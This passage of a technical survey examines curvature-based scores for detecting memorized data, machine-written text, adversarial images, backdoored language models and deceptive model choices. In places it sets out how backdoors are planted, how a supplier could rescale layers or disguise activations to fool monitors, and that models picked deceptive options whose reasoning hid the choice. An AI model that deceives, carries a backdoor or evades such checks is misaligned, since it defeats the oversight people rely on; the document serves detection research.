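The strongest evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients are known from theory. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) compares estimates with these values across several orders of magnitude in model size. It notes that the right step size depends on both the local geometry and the model's size. Estimates also depend on the data, but *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that the walk barely changes when patterns that hardly affect the model's gradients nearby are removed from the data. This insensitivity also limits detectors that sample weights to find anomalies.

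### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids much of the rescaling problem. In f(x) = abx, gradient descent with very small steps changes a² and b² by equal amounts, so their difference stays constant. A run that starts with equal weights therefore ends near (1, 1) and never reaches (10, 0.1). Weight decay brings the problem back because it shrinks the difference. In a run that starts from (10, 0.1), it would slowly lower the trace from 100 toward 2 while the function stayed almost the same.

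| Comparison | What can mislead | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights, two datasets | Different confidence on each dataset | Match the average loss |
| Checkpoints of one run | Weight decay, learning-rate changes, rising confidence | Compare with normal runs at the same step |
| Same training settings, different seeds | Chance differences between runs | Use many normal runs as a reference |
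| Different training settings | Learning rate, batch size, augmentation | Compare only models with matching settings |
| Layers of one network | Rescaling between layers | Compare each layer with the same layer in normal runs |
| Different architectures | Different loss surfaces | No generally accepted correction |

Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude the last kind of comparison from their tests. They also measure every model on the same training points, because changing the points changes the loss surface.

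The row on layers matters for monitors designed to find the most unusual layer. At (a, b) = (10, 0.1), the curvature is 0.01 for a and 100 for b, but at (1, 1) it is 1 for both. Multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight gives 1 in all four cases.

An untrusted supplier can rescale a model's layers to give the trace a normal-looking value. For a ReLU network without bias terms, one defense is to compute the lowest trace that rescaling whole layers can achieve. If every layer's trace is positive, this minimum equals the number of layers times the geometric mean of their traces. For f(x) = abx with layer traces of 0.01 and 100, it is 2 × √(0.01 × 100) = 2, the same as for the weights (1, 1). The minimum does not correct for rescaling individual neurons or for the other symmetries of transformers.

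Input curvature avoids the problem of equivalent weights because two networks that compute the same function have the same input curvature. But it depends on the units of the input. Measuring pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies second derivatives with respect to those values by 65,025. Dinh and colleagues make the same point about input gradients. Scores from two systems are therefore comparable only if both use the same input units.

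## How well has curvature around an input detected memorized or machine-written data?

Researchers have used input curvature, or scores derived from it, to find memorized images, wrong labels and machine-written text, often with few test vectors. Most of these detectors do far better than guessing. But in several experiments a simpler quantity did as well or better, and some of the scores may not measure curvature.

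### Memorized images and wrong labels

A network has memorized a training image if it classifies the image correctly only because the image was in the training set. In 2020, Feldman and Zhang measured this directly by training thousands of networks on different subsets of the data. An image's memorization score is the chance of a correct prediction with the image in the training set, minus the chance without it. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* tests whether measuring the curvature around each image while training a single network can replace this procedure.

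The curvature score estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the input Hessian from ten random-sign vectors per image, using finite differences with a step of h = 0.001. It leaves out the division by h² because only the ranking of the images matters. Each image's final score is the average of the estimates made after each training epoch.

The researchers average over epochs because curvature rises and then falls during training. On CIFAR-100, the average curvature of the training images peaked around epoch 20, when the network began to overfit. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident, and a very confident prediction hardly responds to small changes in the image. In a two-class classifier, raising confidence from 50 to 99.9 percent cuts the squared curvature by a factor of about 60,000, even if nothing else about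 the network changes.

The 5,000 images that Feldman and Zhang found most memorized had above-average curvature at every epoch. Curvature from a single epoch just before overfitting matched Feldman and Zhang's scores as well as the running average did, but curvature from later epochs matched less well. Someone who receives only a finished model therefore has only the less informative late values.

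The researchers compared the two sets of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a multiple of the other. With weight decay, the similarity was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. Among the most memorized images, it was 0.90 and 0.87. These figures overstate the agreement, because unrelated lists of positive numbers also have a positive cosine similarity. Two unrelated lists have a similarity of 0.5 if each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and 0.89 if one is nearly constant and the other has a standard deviation of half its mean. The researchers also chose the step h that gave the best match to Feldman and Zhang's scores.

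More convincing evidence comes from images that a person can check. In networks trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicate pairs with different labels. On ImageNet, 45 of the top 100 did. Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed these pairs.

The researchers also changed some labels at random and tested whether curvature could find them. The table compares curvature's AUROC with those of two other methods. Confident Learning trains extra networks to look for labels that conflict with the networks' predictions, and the low-confidence score is 1 minus the network's confidence.

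| Data and share of wrong labels | Curvature | Confident Learning | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.974 | 0.924 | 0.842 |
| CIFAR-10, 4% | 0.955 | 0.934 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.815 |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 0.909 | 0.831 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-100, 4% | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.834 |

Curvature detected wrong labels best when they were rare. On CIFAR-100 with 10 percent wrong labels, it was barely better than low confidence, which can be computed without gradients. Real labeling mistakes are probably harder to find than random ones, since people tend to confuse classes that look alike.

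An AUROC of 0.974 is good enough for choosing which images in a dataset to check by hand. If 1 percent of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were mislabeled, 500 labels would be wrong. If the scores of correctly labeled and mislabeled images were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1 percent of the correctly labeled images would catch about 330 of the mislabeled ones. A person would then have to check about 825 images instead of 50,000.

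### How ten vectors can be enough

Estimating the squared norm with ten random vectors can leave a relative standard error of up to 45 percent. The memorization scores are much more precise because they also average over training epochs. With ten vectors per epoch and 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, each image's score combines 3,000 draws. If every epoch contributed equally, the relative standard error would be at most 2.6 percent.

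*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* averages curvature over networks instead of epochs. It uses 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet, and measures curvature at the end of training, again with ten vectors per image, so each CIFAR-100 score combines 10,000 draws. The researchers report that results changed little with 5 or 20 vectors, or with step sizes h up to 0.1.

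Few vectors can also be enough for a single network if the true curvature varies widely between images. Suppose it typically varies by a factor of ten, so that its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 2.3. For a rank-one Hessian and vectors with normal entries, the noise in the logarithm of the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.70 with five vectors, 0.47 with ten and 0.32 with twenty. By the formula for noisy detectors, this noise lowers the separation by about 4, 2 and 1 percent, so doubling the number of vectors would hardly improve detection.

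The researchers found a nearly linear relation between curvature and memorization, but their method hides much of the variation between images. They sorted the images into 50 groups by memorization score and plotted each group's average score against its *highest* curvature. The plot doesn't show how well the curvature of one image in one network predicts that image's score.

They also prove that an image's memorization score is at most a multiple of its expected curvature plus a constant. For realistic datasets, the constant can be too large for the theorem to be informative. One of its terms is about four times the number of training images, multiplied by the gap between training and test loss as a fraction of the largest possible loss. With 50,000 images, this term alone exceeds 1, the highest possible memorization score, unless the gap is below 0.0005 percent of the largest possible loss.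 The theorem also concerns the trace of the Hessian, whereas the experiments estimate its squared norm.

### Copying in image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Such models sometimes reproduce training images. To study when this happens, Sule and colleagues trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images and on two sets of portraits. At each checkpoint, they generated 10,000 images and counted one as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

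Smaller training sets led to far more copying. With 128 ImageNet training images, 99.8 percent of the generated images were copies after 150,000 steps. The share peaked at 19.9 percent with 1,024 training images and at 0.57 percent with 2,048.

The average curvature of the training images rose with the share of copies, but it also rose before copying began, so a rise alone isn't a reliable sign of copying. The curvature of held-out images, which the model never trained on, was more informative. On the portraits, it diverged from the training curvature at about the step where copying accelerated. On ImageNet, it fell to a minimum and then rose as copying became heavy. The loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so monitoring that loss alone would not have revealed the copying.

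The alarm may still come after copying has begun. Sule and colleagues propose stopping training when the relative gap between training and held-out curvature is largest, which happened at around 100,000 steps on ImageNet. The model trained on 128 pictures had already produced its first copies at step 3,000. They acknowledge that the peak marks a period of heavy copying and that detecting when copying begins would require a better statistic.

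The results were weaker for individual images. Images that a model had copied generally had higher average curvature than images it had not copied. But once a model reproduced every training image, an image's curvature did not predict how many copies of that image the model produced.

Part of this difference between averages and individual images could come from estimation noise. Although Sule and colleagues define curvature as a squared Frobenius norm, their additional ImageNet experiments estimate the trace, in which positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel. Each image's score uses only 32 draws, each with a new noise level, new image noise and a new random-sign vector, whereas an average over 1,024 held-out images combines 32,768 draws. Scoring each image twice with independent draws would show how much of the variation is noise.

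Sule and colleagues also consider another explanation, that an image's influence depends on how the model would behave without it. They removed the ten most-copied pictures from two training sets and trained new models. At the removed pictures, the new models' curvature roughly followed the difference in loss between the old and new models. This relation broke down late in training, when the curvature rose while the loss difference kept falling. The approach also requires a second training run, which cancels much of the computation saved by estimating curvature quickly.

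### Subtracting ordinary curvature

Curvature can be high without memorization. If a prompt asks for a black background, the background will look the same in every generated image, and the model's log-probability will curve sharply there even though the model hasn't copied anything. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses this by subtracting the curvature of a less overfitted model, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier checkpoint.

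Their experiments use Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They estimate the diagonal of the input Hessian, which gives a separate curvature value for each position in the image. They multiply each entry of a random-sign vector z by the matching entry of (A − B)z, where A and B are the two Hessians, and average the results over 16 vectors. Using the same z for both Hessians reduces the noise in the difference. Averaging the map over all positions gives a Hutchinson estimate of the trace difference, up to a constant factor.

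The table shows how well such averages separated prompts known to produce memorized images from other prompts. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of memorized prompts caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 0.861, 8.2% | 0.775, 0% |
| Curvature minus curvature without the prompt | 0.997, 98.2% | 0.995, 95.0% |
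| Squared gradient difference | 0.997, 98.2% | 0.997, 96.8% |
| Attention map | 0.886, 39.0% | 0.945, 87.7% |

Curvature alone had a respectable AUROC on version 1.4 but was nearly useless at the stricter threshold. Both curvature scores used the same number of vectors. Subtraction helped mainly by removing ordinary differences between images, which more vectors could not have done.

The score in the third row requires no second derivatives. It is the squared difference between the gradients of the log-probability with and without the prompt. For exact probabilities, its average over prompts equals the average curvature difference. It detected memorized prompts at least as well as the Hessian-based score.

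The Hessian was more useful for finding which part of an image the model had copied. Kim and Lee measured the overlap between their maps and the known copied regions, dividing the area shared by both by the area covered by either. For partly copied images from version 1.4, the overlap was 0.899 with curvature differences and 0.830 with squared gradient differences. Curvature alone reached 0.586, hardly better than the 0.560 from marking the entire image as copied.

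In a separate comparison, one vector did nearly as well as 16. The overlap was 0.884 with one vector and 0.920 with 16 on version 1.4, and 0.894 and 0.943 on version 2.1. On version 1.4, one vector added 0.03 seconds to a 1.08-second generation, and 16 vectors added 0.42 seconds. How early the method works depends on what it subtracts. At step 20 of 50, with 16 vectors, subtracting the curvature without the prompt gave an overlap no better than marking the whole image. Subtracting the curvature of an earlier checkpoint gave 0.843 at that step on version 1.4, but was also no better than marking the whole image on version 2.1.

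The test prompts may make detection look easier than it would be in practice. About 85 percent of the memorized prompts for version 2 begin with "Shaw Floors", while the non-memorized prompts come from different collections. A detector could benefit from differences between the two sets that are unrelated to memorization. Even at the detection and false-alarm rates measured for version 1.4, only about 9 percent of alarms would be correct if one prompt in a thousand produced a memorized image.

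### DetectGPT

DetectGPT, a 2023 detector of machine-written text, scores a passage by how much its log-probability drops on average across about 100 rewrites. A language model tends to write text that it considers highly probable, so changing a few words usually lowers the probability, whereas changing a person's text can lower or raise it. The language model T5 produces each rewrite by replacing two-word spans until it has changed about 15 percent of the words.

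Mitchell and colleagues derive the connection to curvature by treating a passage as a point x in a continuous space of meanings. Let f(x) be its log-probability and H the Hessian of f with respect to x. For a random vector z and a step h,

z'Hz ≈ (f(x + hz) + f(x − hz) − 2f(x)) / h².

They set h = 1 and average over z. If z and −z are equally likely, the two shifted terms have the same average, so

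−tr(H)/2 ≈ f(x) − E[f(x + z)].

If each rewrite is treated as a point x + z, the right-hand side is the average drop in log-probability that DetectGPT measures. A large drop then corresponds to a strongly negative trace, as at a peak of the log-probability.

Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on text from five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The table compares its average AUROC with those of two simpler scores. One is the average log-probability of the words, and the other uses the logarithm of each word's rank among the model's predictions.

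| Kind of text | DetectGPT | Log-rank | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Stories | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

DetectGPT had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and text. Its advantage was large for news and small for stories. DetectGPT's AUROC was only 0.79 on Wikipedia text from the largest model. Accuracy improved up to about 100 rewrites and then leveled off, so estimation noise was no longer the main limit beyond that point.

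### Does DetectGPT measure a Hessian trace?

The derivation requires the displacements z to average zero and to have uncorrelated entries with variance 1. Nothing ensures that T5's rewrites meet these conditions. If μ is the average displacement, M the average of zz' and g the gradient of f, the second-order approximation becomes

f(x) − E[f(x + z)] ≈ −g·μ − ½tr(HM).

This equals −½tr(H) for every g and H only if μ is zero and M is the identity matrix. The term g·μ does not depend on curvature. For example, the straight line f(x) = 3x has a second derivative of zero, but if rewrites shift x by −0.2 on average, the score is 0.6. T5 could cause such a shift by consistently choosing words to which the scoring model assigns lower probability.

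The matrix M also gives more weight to directions in which T5 tends to change the text. Mitchell and colleagues accept this and describe the score as curvature restricted to realistic text. In support, they found that detection improved with larger T5 models and that replacing words at random worked poorly. Random words make almost any passage less probable, whether a person or a model wrote it.

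The same results fit an explanation that doesn't involve curvature. A passage about an obscure subject has low probability whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a good rewrite keeps the subject. Comparing the passage with its rewrites therefore removes much of the ordinary variation between passages, similar to how Kim and Lee subtract ordinary curvature. Random words are a poor comparison because they destroy the meaning.

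Two further choices make the score a poor estimate of a trace. Each rewrite changes about 15 percent of the words, which is a large step. DetectGPT also adjusts the drop for how much the rewrites' log-probabilities vary, which typically raises the AUROC by about 0.02 but changes the quantity being measured. It is safest to interpret the score as a measure of how much more probable the original wording is than T5's alternatives under a language model.

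### Fast-DetectGPT

If the comparison with alternatives is what matters, a detector may not need rewrites. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, keep the passage fixed and use the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible token at each position. Their score is

(log p(x) − μ) / σ,

where log p(x) is the log-probability of the actual passage. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability if a program drew a new token at each position, always keeping the original text before it. Bao and colleagues by default draw 10,000 alternatives from the model's output, but they also give exact formulas for μ and σ, which remove the sampling noise entirely.

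Suppose a passage has 100 positions, and at each one the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. The passage's log-probability then has a mean μ of −104.0 and a standard deviation σ of 3.5. A writer who picks the most likely word 50 times scores 0, and one who picks it 65 times scores 3. Picking it at the same 65% rate over 25 positions would score 1.5, which helps explain why Bao and colleagues found detection more accurate on longer passages.

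They report typical scores of about 3 for machine-written text and 0 for human text. Text sampled exactly from the scoring model's probabilities would average 0, so a score of 3 suggests that the generators chose likely words more often than those probabilities predict. Detection may therefore depend on the generator's settings. Mitchell and colleagues found that detection was slightly easier, on average, when a generator could choose only among the more likely words.

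The next table gives the AUROCs that Bao and colleagues measured. In the first column, the model that generated the text also scores it. In the second column and the last two, GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, scores every passage.

| Detector | Five open models, own scores | Five open models, GPT-Neo scores | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.955 | 0.874 | 0.822 | 0.623 |
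| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.989 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.906 |

Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate than DetectGPT in every column and about 340 times faster. It finished a set of tests in four minutes, while DetectGPT took 22 hours.

DetectGPT's drop with a different scoring model is larger than it appears in the table, because GPT-Neo is one of the five open models. Across the other four, the average falls from 0.949 to 0.847. Detectors often lack access to the model that wrote the text, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one.

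When the same model supplies the alternatives and the scores, −μ is the total entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions, so the numerator is the log-probability plus the entropy. On the five open models, log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.868 and entropy alone had 0.505, no better than guessing, but the combined and normalized score reached 0.989. Entropy appears to help by correcting for how predictable each passage is. Bao and colleagues call their score "conditional probability curvature", but it does not use a Hessian or small displacements of the passage.

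### Text from stronger models

DetectGPT did much worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from the older open models. With GPT-Neo as the scoring model, its AUROC on GPT-4 text was 0.623, compared with 0.821 for plain log-probability. Log-probability also did better on ChatGPT text, with 0.936 against 0.822. DetectGPT's extra step of rewriting each passage therefore made detection worse on the two strongest generators in the study.

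Fast-DetectGPT performed more consistently across subjects. On GPT-4 text, its AUROC was 0.961 for stories, 0.907 for news and 0.850 for answers to biomedical questions. GPTZero, a commercial detector, scored higher on news (0.982) but lower on stories (0.826). On scientific and German text from older models, Fast-DetectGPT also outperformed detectors trained on labeled examples, which often fail on kinds of text that weren't in their training data.

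Fast-DetectGPT caught 87 percent of ChatGPT's stories while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones. It caught 89 percent of GPT-4's stories, but with a false-alarm rate of up to 10 percent. At that rate, a school that checked 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves could wrongly flag up to 100 of them.

The 1 percent figure is also uncertain because the test used only 150 passages of each kind. One false alarm among 150 human passages is consistent with a true rate of about 0.02 to 3.7 percent. Bao and colleagues also warn that detectors based on language models may wrongly flag non-native English writers more often, so a threshold set on one group's writing may be unfair to another. Deliberate rewriting can make machine-written text harder to detect.

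GPT-4, released in 2023, is the newest generator in either study, so these AUROCs may not hold for models released in 2025 and 2026, whose text may differ in word choice. Anyone using such a detector now would need to remeasure its error rates on text from current models and on human writing of the same kind and length.

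## Can these estimates reveal backdoors, unfamiliar inputs or deception?

Parameter curvature can describe how a network handles a single input, as well as how sharp its training loss is overall. Researchers have used the curvature for single inputs to look for adversarial images. A method based on related mathematics almost perfectly separated prompts that trigger a backdoor from normal prompts in two language models. The evidence on deception is weaker, and most of it concerns quantities other than a Jacobian or Hessian.

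### Adversarial images and the Fisher trace

Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, score an image by the trace of its Fisher matrix with respect to the network's parameters. The trace is the sum of p_c‖g_c‖² over all classes, where p_c is the network's predicted probability for class c and g_c is the gradient of log p_c with respect to the parameters. A large trace means small changes to the parameters would change the predicted probabilities a lot. They interpret this as a sign that the image doesn't fit what the network has learned.

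This trace needs no random vectors, because with ten classes, ten backward passes give the exact value. Merging all classes except the predicted one reduces the work to a single pass.

In a test on a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, slight alterations to the images lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 52.5 percent. The trace of the Fisher matrix distinguished altered from original images with an AUROC of 0.94. Measuring the matrix along a single direction, the gradient for the predicted class, did almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.93.

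The computation has no sampling noise, so more computation could not have raised the 0.94. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with 1 percent false alarms would catch about 45 percent of the altered images. The score may do better on images that fool the network, because Martin and Elster also counted as adversarial the altered images that the network still labeled correctly, which were about half of the total.

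Like input curvature, the trace may mostly reflect how confident the network is. For two classes, it equals q(1 − q) times the squared length of the gradient of the log-odds, where q is the predicted probability. If q falls from 0.99 to 0.6 and that gradient stays the same, the trace rises 24-fold. An alteration that pushes an image just across the boundary between two digits leaves the network unsure, so the trace would rise for that reason alone. Confidence can be computed without a backward pass, so it is the natural baseline for this detector.

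MNIST is also an easy test. Martin and Elster found that a related score, which measures how much each pixel affects the Fisher matrix, distinguished the two groups less clearly on CIFAR-10.

### Why a backdoor can leave the trace unchanged

The trace of the parameter Hessian has done poorly at identifying compromised models. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) found that backdoored image classifiers had higher traces than clean ones for some network designs, but a trace half as large for another. They concluded that the trace would not help detect backdoors.

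An argument by Keenan and colleagues may explain why. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally without the trigger. In the worked example with ten outliers, moving the weights by a distance of 1 raises the loss on normal inputs by 25 along an outlier direction but hardly at all along a bulk direction. A backdoor that used the outlier directions would damage normal performance enough for ordinary accuracy tests to detect. The change to the weights should therefore lie mostly in the flat bulk directions, where it can leave the Hessian on normal inputs almost the same.

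This argument is about where the weights move. A triggered input can be detected only if the loss on it is also sensitive to the flat directions. Keenan and colleagues checked both conditions in a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it on clean data before adding a backdoor, so they could subtract one set of weights from the other.

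In this network, 127 eigenvectors, or 1 percent of all directions, accounted for 90 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. Capturing 90 percent of the gradient's squared length took 208 eigenvectors for normal inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. The weight change that created the backdoor was also more concentrated in flat directions than the original weights were.

The separation is far from complete. The 1,605 eigenvectors are the sharpest 13 percent of directions, so triggered gradients still overlap with the directions that normal inputs use. Keenan and colleagues derived a condition under which detection works despite this overlap, which requires a certain ratio to exceed 1. The ratio was 1.15 in this network, but they caution that larger models may behave differently.

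### Comparing inputs instead of summarizing a matrix

A trace adds up curvature over all directions and discards the directions themselves. Keenan and colleagues keep some of that information by asking whether a new input depends on the same weights as inputs known to be normal. They call this functional attribution. It works as follows:

1. The user collects trusted inputs, on which the model is known to behave normally.
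2. Starting from the trained weights, a program takes a random walk, the same kind that researchers use to estimate the local learning coefficient. The walk visits hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of the model.
3. At each version, the program records the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. For the new input, it treats the original model's own output as the correct answer, so it needs no labels.
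4. It computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, then averages. A low average signals an anomaly.

If two inputs rely on the same features, weight changes that damage one prediction should also damage the other. A triggered input relies on a separate mechanism, so its loss should rise and fall at different times from the loss on normal inputs.

For small weight changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs with gradients g and h is approximately

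g'Σh, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Here H is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. As in estimates of the local learning coefficient, β sets the strength of that loss and γ sets the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. Flat directions count the most because the walk moves furthest along them.

Suppose only two directions matter, and Σ gives the sharp one a weight of 0.1 and the flat one a weight of 1. A trusted input has gradient (10, 0).

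| New input | Gradient | Squared gradient length | Variance of its loss | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (8, 1) | 65 | 7.4 | 0.93 |
| Triggered | (1, 8) | 65 | 64.1 | 0.04 |

The correlation can distinguish the two inputs because it depends on the gradient's direction. The gradient's length can't, and neither can the trace of the Hessian on trusted data, because that Hessian is the same in both rows.

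Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022) make a similar comparison in their work on generalization, *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*. They measure how far a training step on one input moves the network's output on another. For a network with one output, this depends on the dot product of the two output gradients, which is an entry of the neural tangent kernel. When they trained a network on digits with some wrong labels, the kernel's trace leveled off briefly as test accuracy peaked, then grew again as the network overfitted. The trace can help track a training run, but it leaves out the kernel's off-diagonal entries, which show whether two inputs depend on the same weights.

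The variance column in the table suggests a simpler detector. Keenan and colleagues observed that the losses of anomalous inputs tend to vary more along the walk. The variance is g'Σg, and a program could compute it without a walk from a sketch of the Hessian, meaning a low-rank approximation built from products with random vectors. If v₁, …, v_k are the dominant eigenvectors and λ₁, …, λ_k their eigenvalues, then

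g'Σg ≈ (1/γ) × (‖g‖² − Σᵢ (vᵢ·g)² βλᵢ/(βλᵢ + γ)),

where the sum runs over the k eigenvectors. The formula starts with the squared length of the gradient and subtracts most of the part that lies in sharp directions. For a positive semidefinite Hessian, it overestimates the variance by a fraction of at most βλ/γ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue left out. The sketch can therefore be crude if the bulk eigenvalues are small compared with γ/β. Each new input then needs one gradient and k dot products, but the program has to store k vectors as long as the list of parameters. Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation by default because large variances can otherwise dominate the score.

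### How much the method depends on curvature

Keenan and colleagues used settings that make curvature matter less than their theory suggests. With β defined relative to the average loss, their image experiments correspond to β = 100 and γ = 10,000. A direction with curvature 1 then gets only 1 percent less weight than a flat one, and the weight halves at a curvature of 100. In the language experiments, it halves at a curvature of 5,000.

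Under this approximation, the score is close to the plain cosine between two gradients. It ignores how the random walk adapts its step size to each weight, but it fits the paper's finding that detection on one test model stayed strong across a wide range of settings once γ exceeded 1,000. The flat-direction argument may explain why triggered and normal gradients point in different directions, but the detector doesn't need an accurate estimate of the Hessian.

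The method needs enough random weight changes, each of which acts much like a test vector. For a small random step z with independent standard normal entries, two losses with gradients g and h change by g·z and h·z. The average product of these changes is g·h, by the same identity that underlies the Hutchinson estimator. With T independent draws, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard deviation of about 1/√T, or 0.1 for 100 draws and 0.06 for 250. Successive points on a random walk are not independent, so the real error is larger. On the one image model where Keenan and colleagues varied the number of draws, results were unstable below 100 and stabilized beyond 250.

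### Backdoors in image and language models

Keenan and colleagues trained versions of two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), to respond to a trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. They compared functional attribution with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives AUROCs, with the best result from those four detectors in the third column.

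| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase, early in training | Gemma | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Trigger phrase, end of training | Gemma | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Trigger phrase, early in training | Llama | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Trigger phrase, end of training | Llama | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger inferred from a biography | Gemma | 0.761 | 0.982 |
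| Trigger phrase, activations trained to look normal | Gemma | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution's advantage is largest where the trigger is a fact about the user that the model has to infer. In the last row, training a model to disguise its activations weakened the other detectors but not functional attribution. However, that disguise targeted a detector based on activations. An attacker who knew about functional attribution might instead train the model so that its losses on triggered and trusted inputs moved together, and this experiment doesn't test that.

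The fixed reply made detection easier in this test, since every triggered prompt produced the same hostile sentence and normal prompts produced ordinary answers. Searching the outputs for that sentence would also have separated the two groups perfectly. Because the method measures the loss on the model's own output, the high AUROCs may partly reflect the unusual output rather than a hidden mechanism.

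A test on arithmetic models avoids this problem. These models judge sums as true or false, using normal rules if the prompt names Alice and a wrong rule if it names Bob. With only Alice's examples as the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all test inputs with one another perfectly separated Bob's examples from Alice's. The possible outputs were the same for both characters, but the prompts contained different names, so the names rather than the reasoning could explain part of the result.

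Each language test used 313 normal prompts. Even if none of them caused a false alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 percent.

Keenan and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of backdoor and image dataset. They rated each defense by adding 1 to the drop in the backdoor's success rate, subtracting any drop in normal accuracy, and halving the result. A perfect defense against a backdoor that always works scores 1, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The next table shows average ratings by the share of training images that carried the trigger.

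| Share of training images with the trigger | Best existing method | Attribution, one input at a time | Attribution, all inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, no method did much better than doing nothing. Poor detection may not be the only reason. A backdoor planted with so few images may often fail to work, which leaves a defense little room to lower its success rate. If the backdoor works 40 percent of the time, even a perfect defense scores only 0.7.

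The 5 percent results are somewhat optimistic. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each method its best rating, and finding that threshold requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. They also tried three ways of combining the correlations for one input at a time, and the 0.93 comes from the best of the three. For one backdoor on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the other two scored 0.5, no better than doing nothing. Someone who doesn't know what the anomaly looks like has no sure way to pick the best of the three.

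### Computation time

With 1,000 draws on one H100, a high-end AI chip, functional attribution took about 12 seconds per prompt for the Gemma model and 26 seconds for Llama. Activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt for Gemma. Checking a million Gemma prompts with functional attribution would take one chip about 139 days. Using 250 draws would cut this to about 35 days, but Keenan and colleagues tested that reduction only on an image model.

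One proposed detector has two stages. An activation-based monitor, which takes little compute and has a low threshold, first selects the prompts for functional attribution. This monitor could still miss backdoors with disguised activations.

### The same method on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Functional attribution doesn't assume that the anomaly is a backdoor, and Keenan and colleagues also tested whether it could recognize images from outside the training data. For this test, they based the score on shifts in the model's whole set of predicted probabilities instead of the loss on its top prediction. The table compares functional attribution's AUROCs with those of two simpler methods, one that measures the distance to the nearest normal examples and one that uses the model's highest predicted probability.

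| Training data and unfamiliar images | Attribution, one input at a time | Attribution, all inputs together | Nearest neighbors | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 0.865 | 0.852 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | 0.904 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 0.797 | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 0.811 | 0.862 | 0.824 | 0.778 |

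When the unfamiliar images resembled the training data, both versions of attribution did worse than the highest predicted probability, which the model computes anyway. The version that compares all inputs together did best on images very different from the training data. It can benefit from similarities among the unfamiliar images, but not if anomalies arrive one at a time.

For adversarial images on CIFAR-10, the same version had AUROCs between 0.880 and 0.982, depending on how the images were altered. These numbers aren't directly comparable with Martin and Elster's 0.94 on digits, because the data, networks and alterations differ.

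### Unstable answers

The closest evidence on deception comes from perturbing a model and checking whether its answer changes. None of the deception experiments below estimates a Jacobian or a Hessian.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between an honest and a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty led to a loss, such as missing out on a raise by crediting a colleague. The researchers then reworded the dilemma, generated new responses to it, or added random noise to the activations. Deceptive choices flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

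The models' reasoning was a poor predictor of these choices. Yuan and colleagues removed any stated decision from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, which correctly predicted about 97 percent of the honest recommendations but only 53 percent of the deceptive ones, about as good as guessing. A signal from inside the model would therefore be useful.

Part of the difference in stability could arise because honest answers are more common. When the models answered without reasoning, they preferred the honest option about 80 percent of the time. Suppose every response had an 80 percent chance of being honest, whatever the dilemma. A new response would then reverse a deceptive answer 80 percent of the time and an honest one only 20 percent of the time, even if deception were not inherently less stable than honesty.

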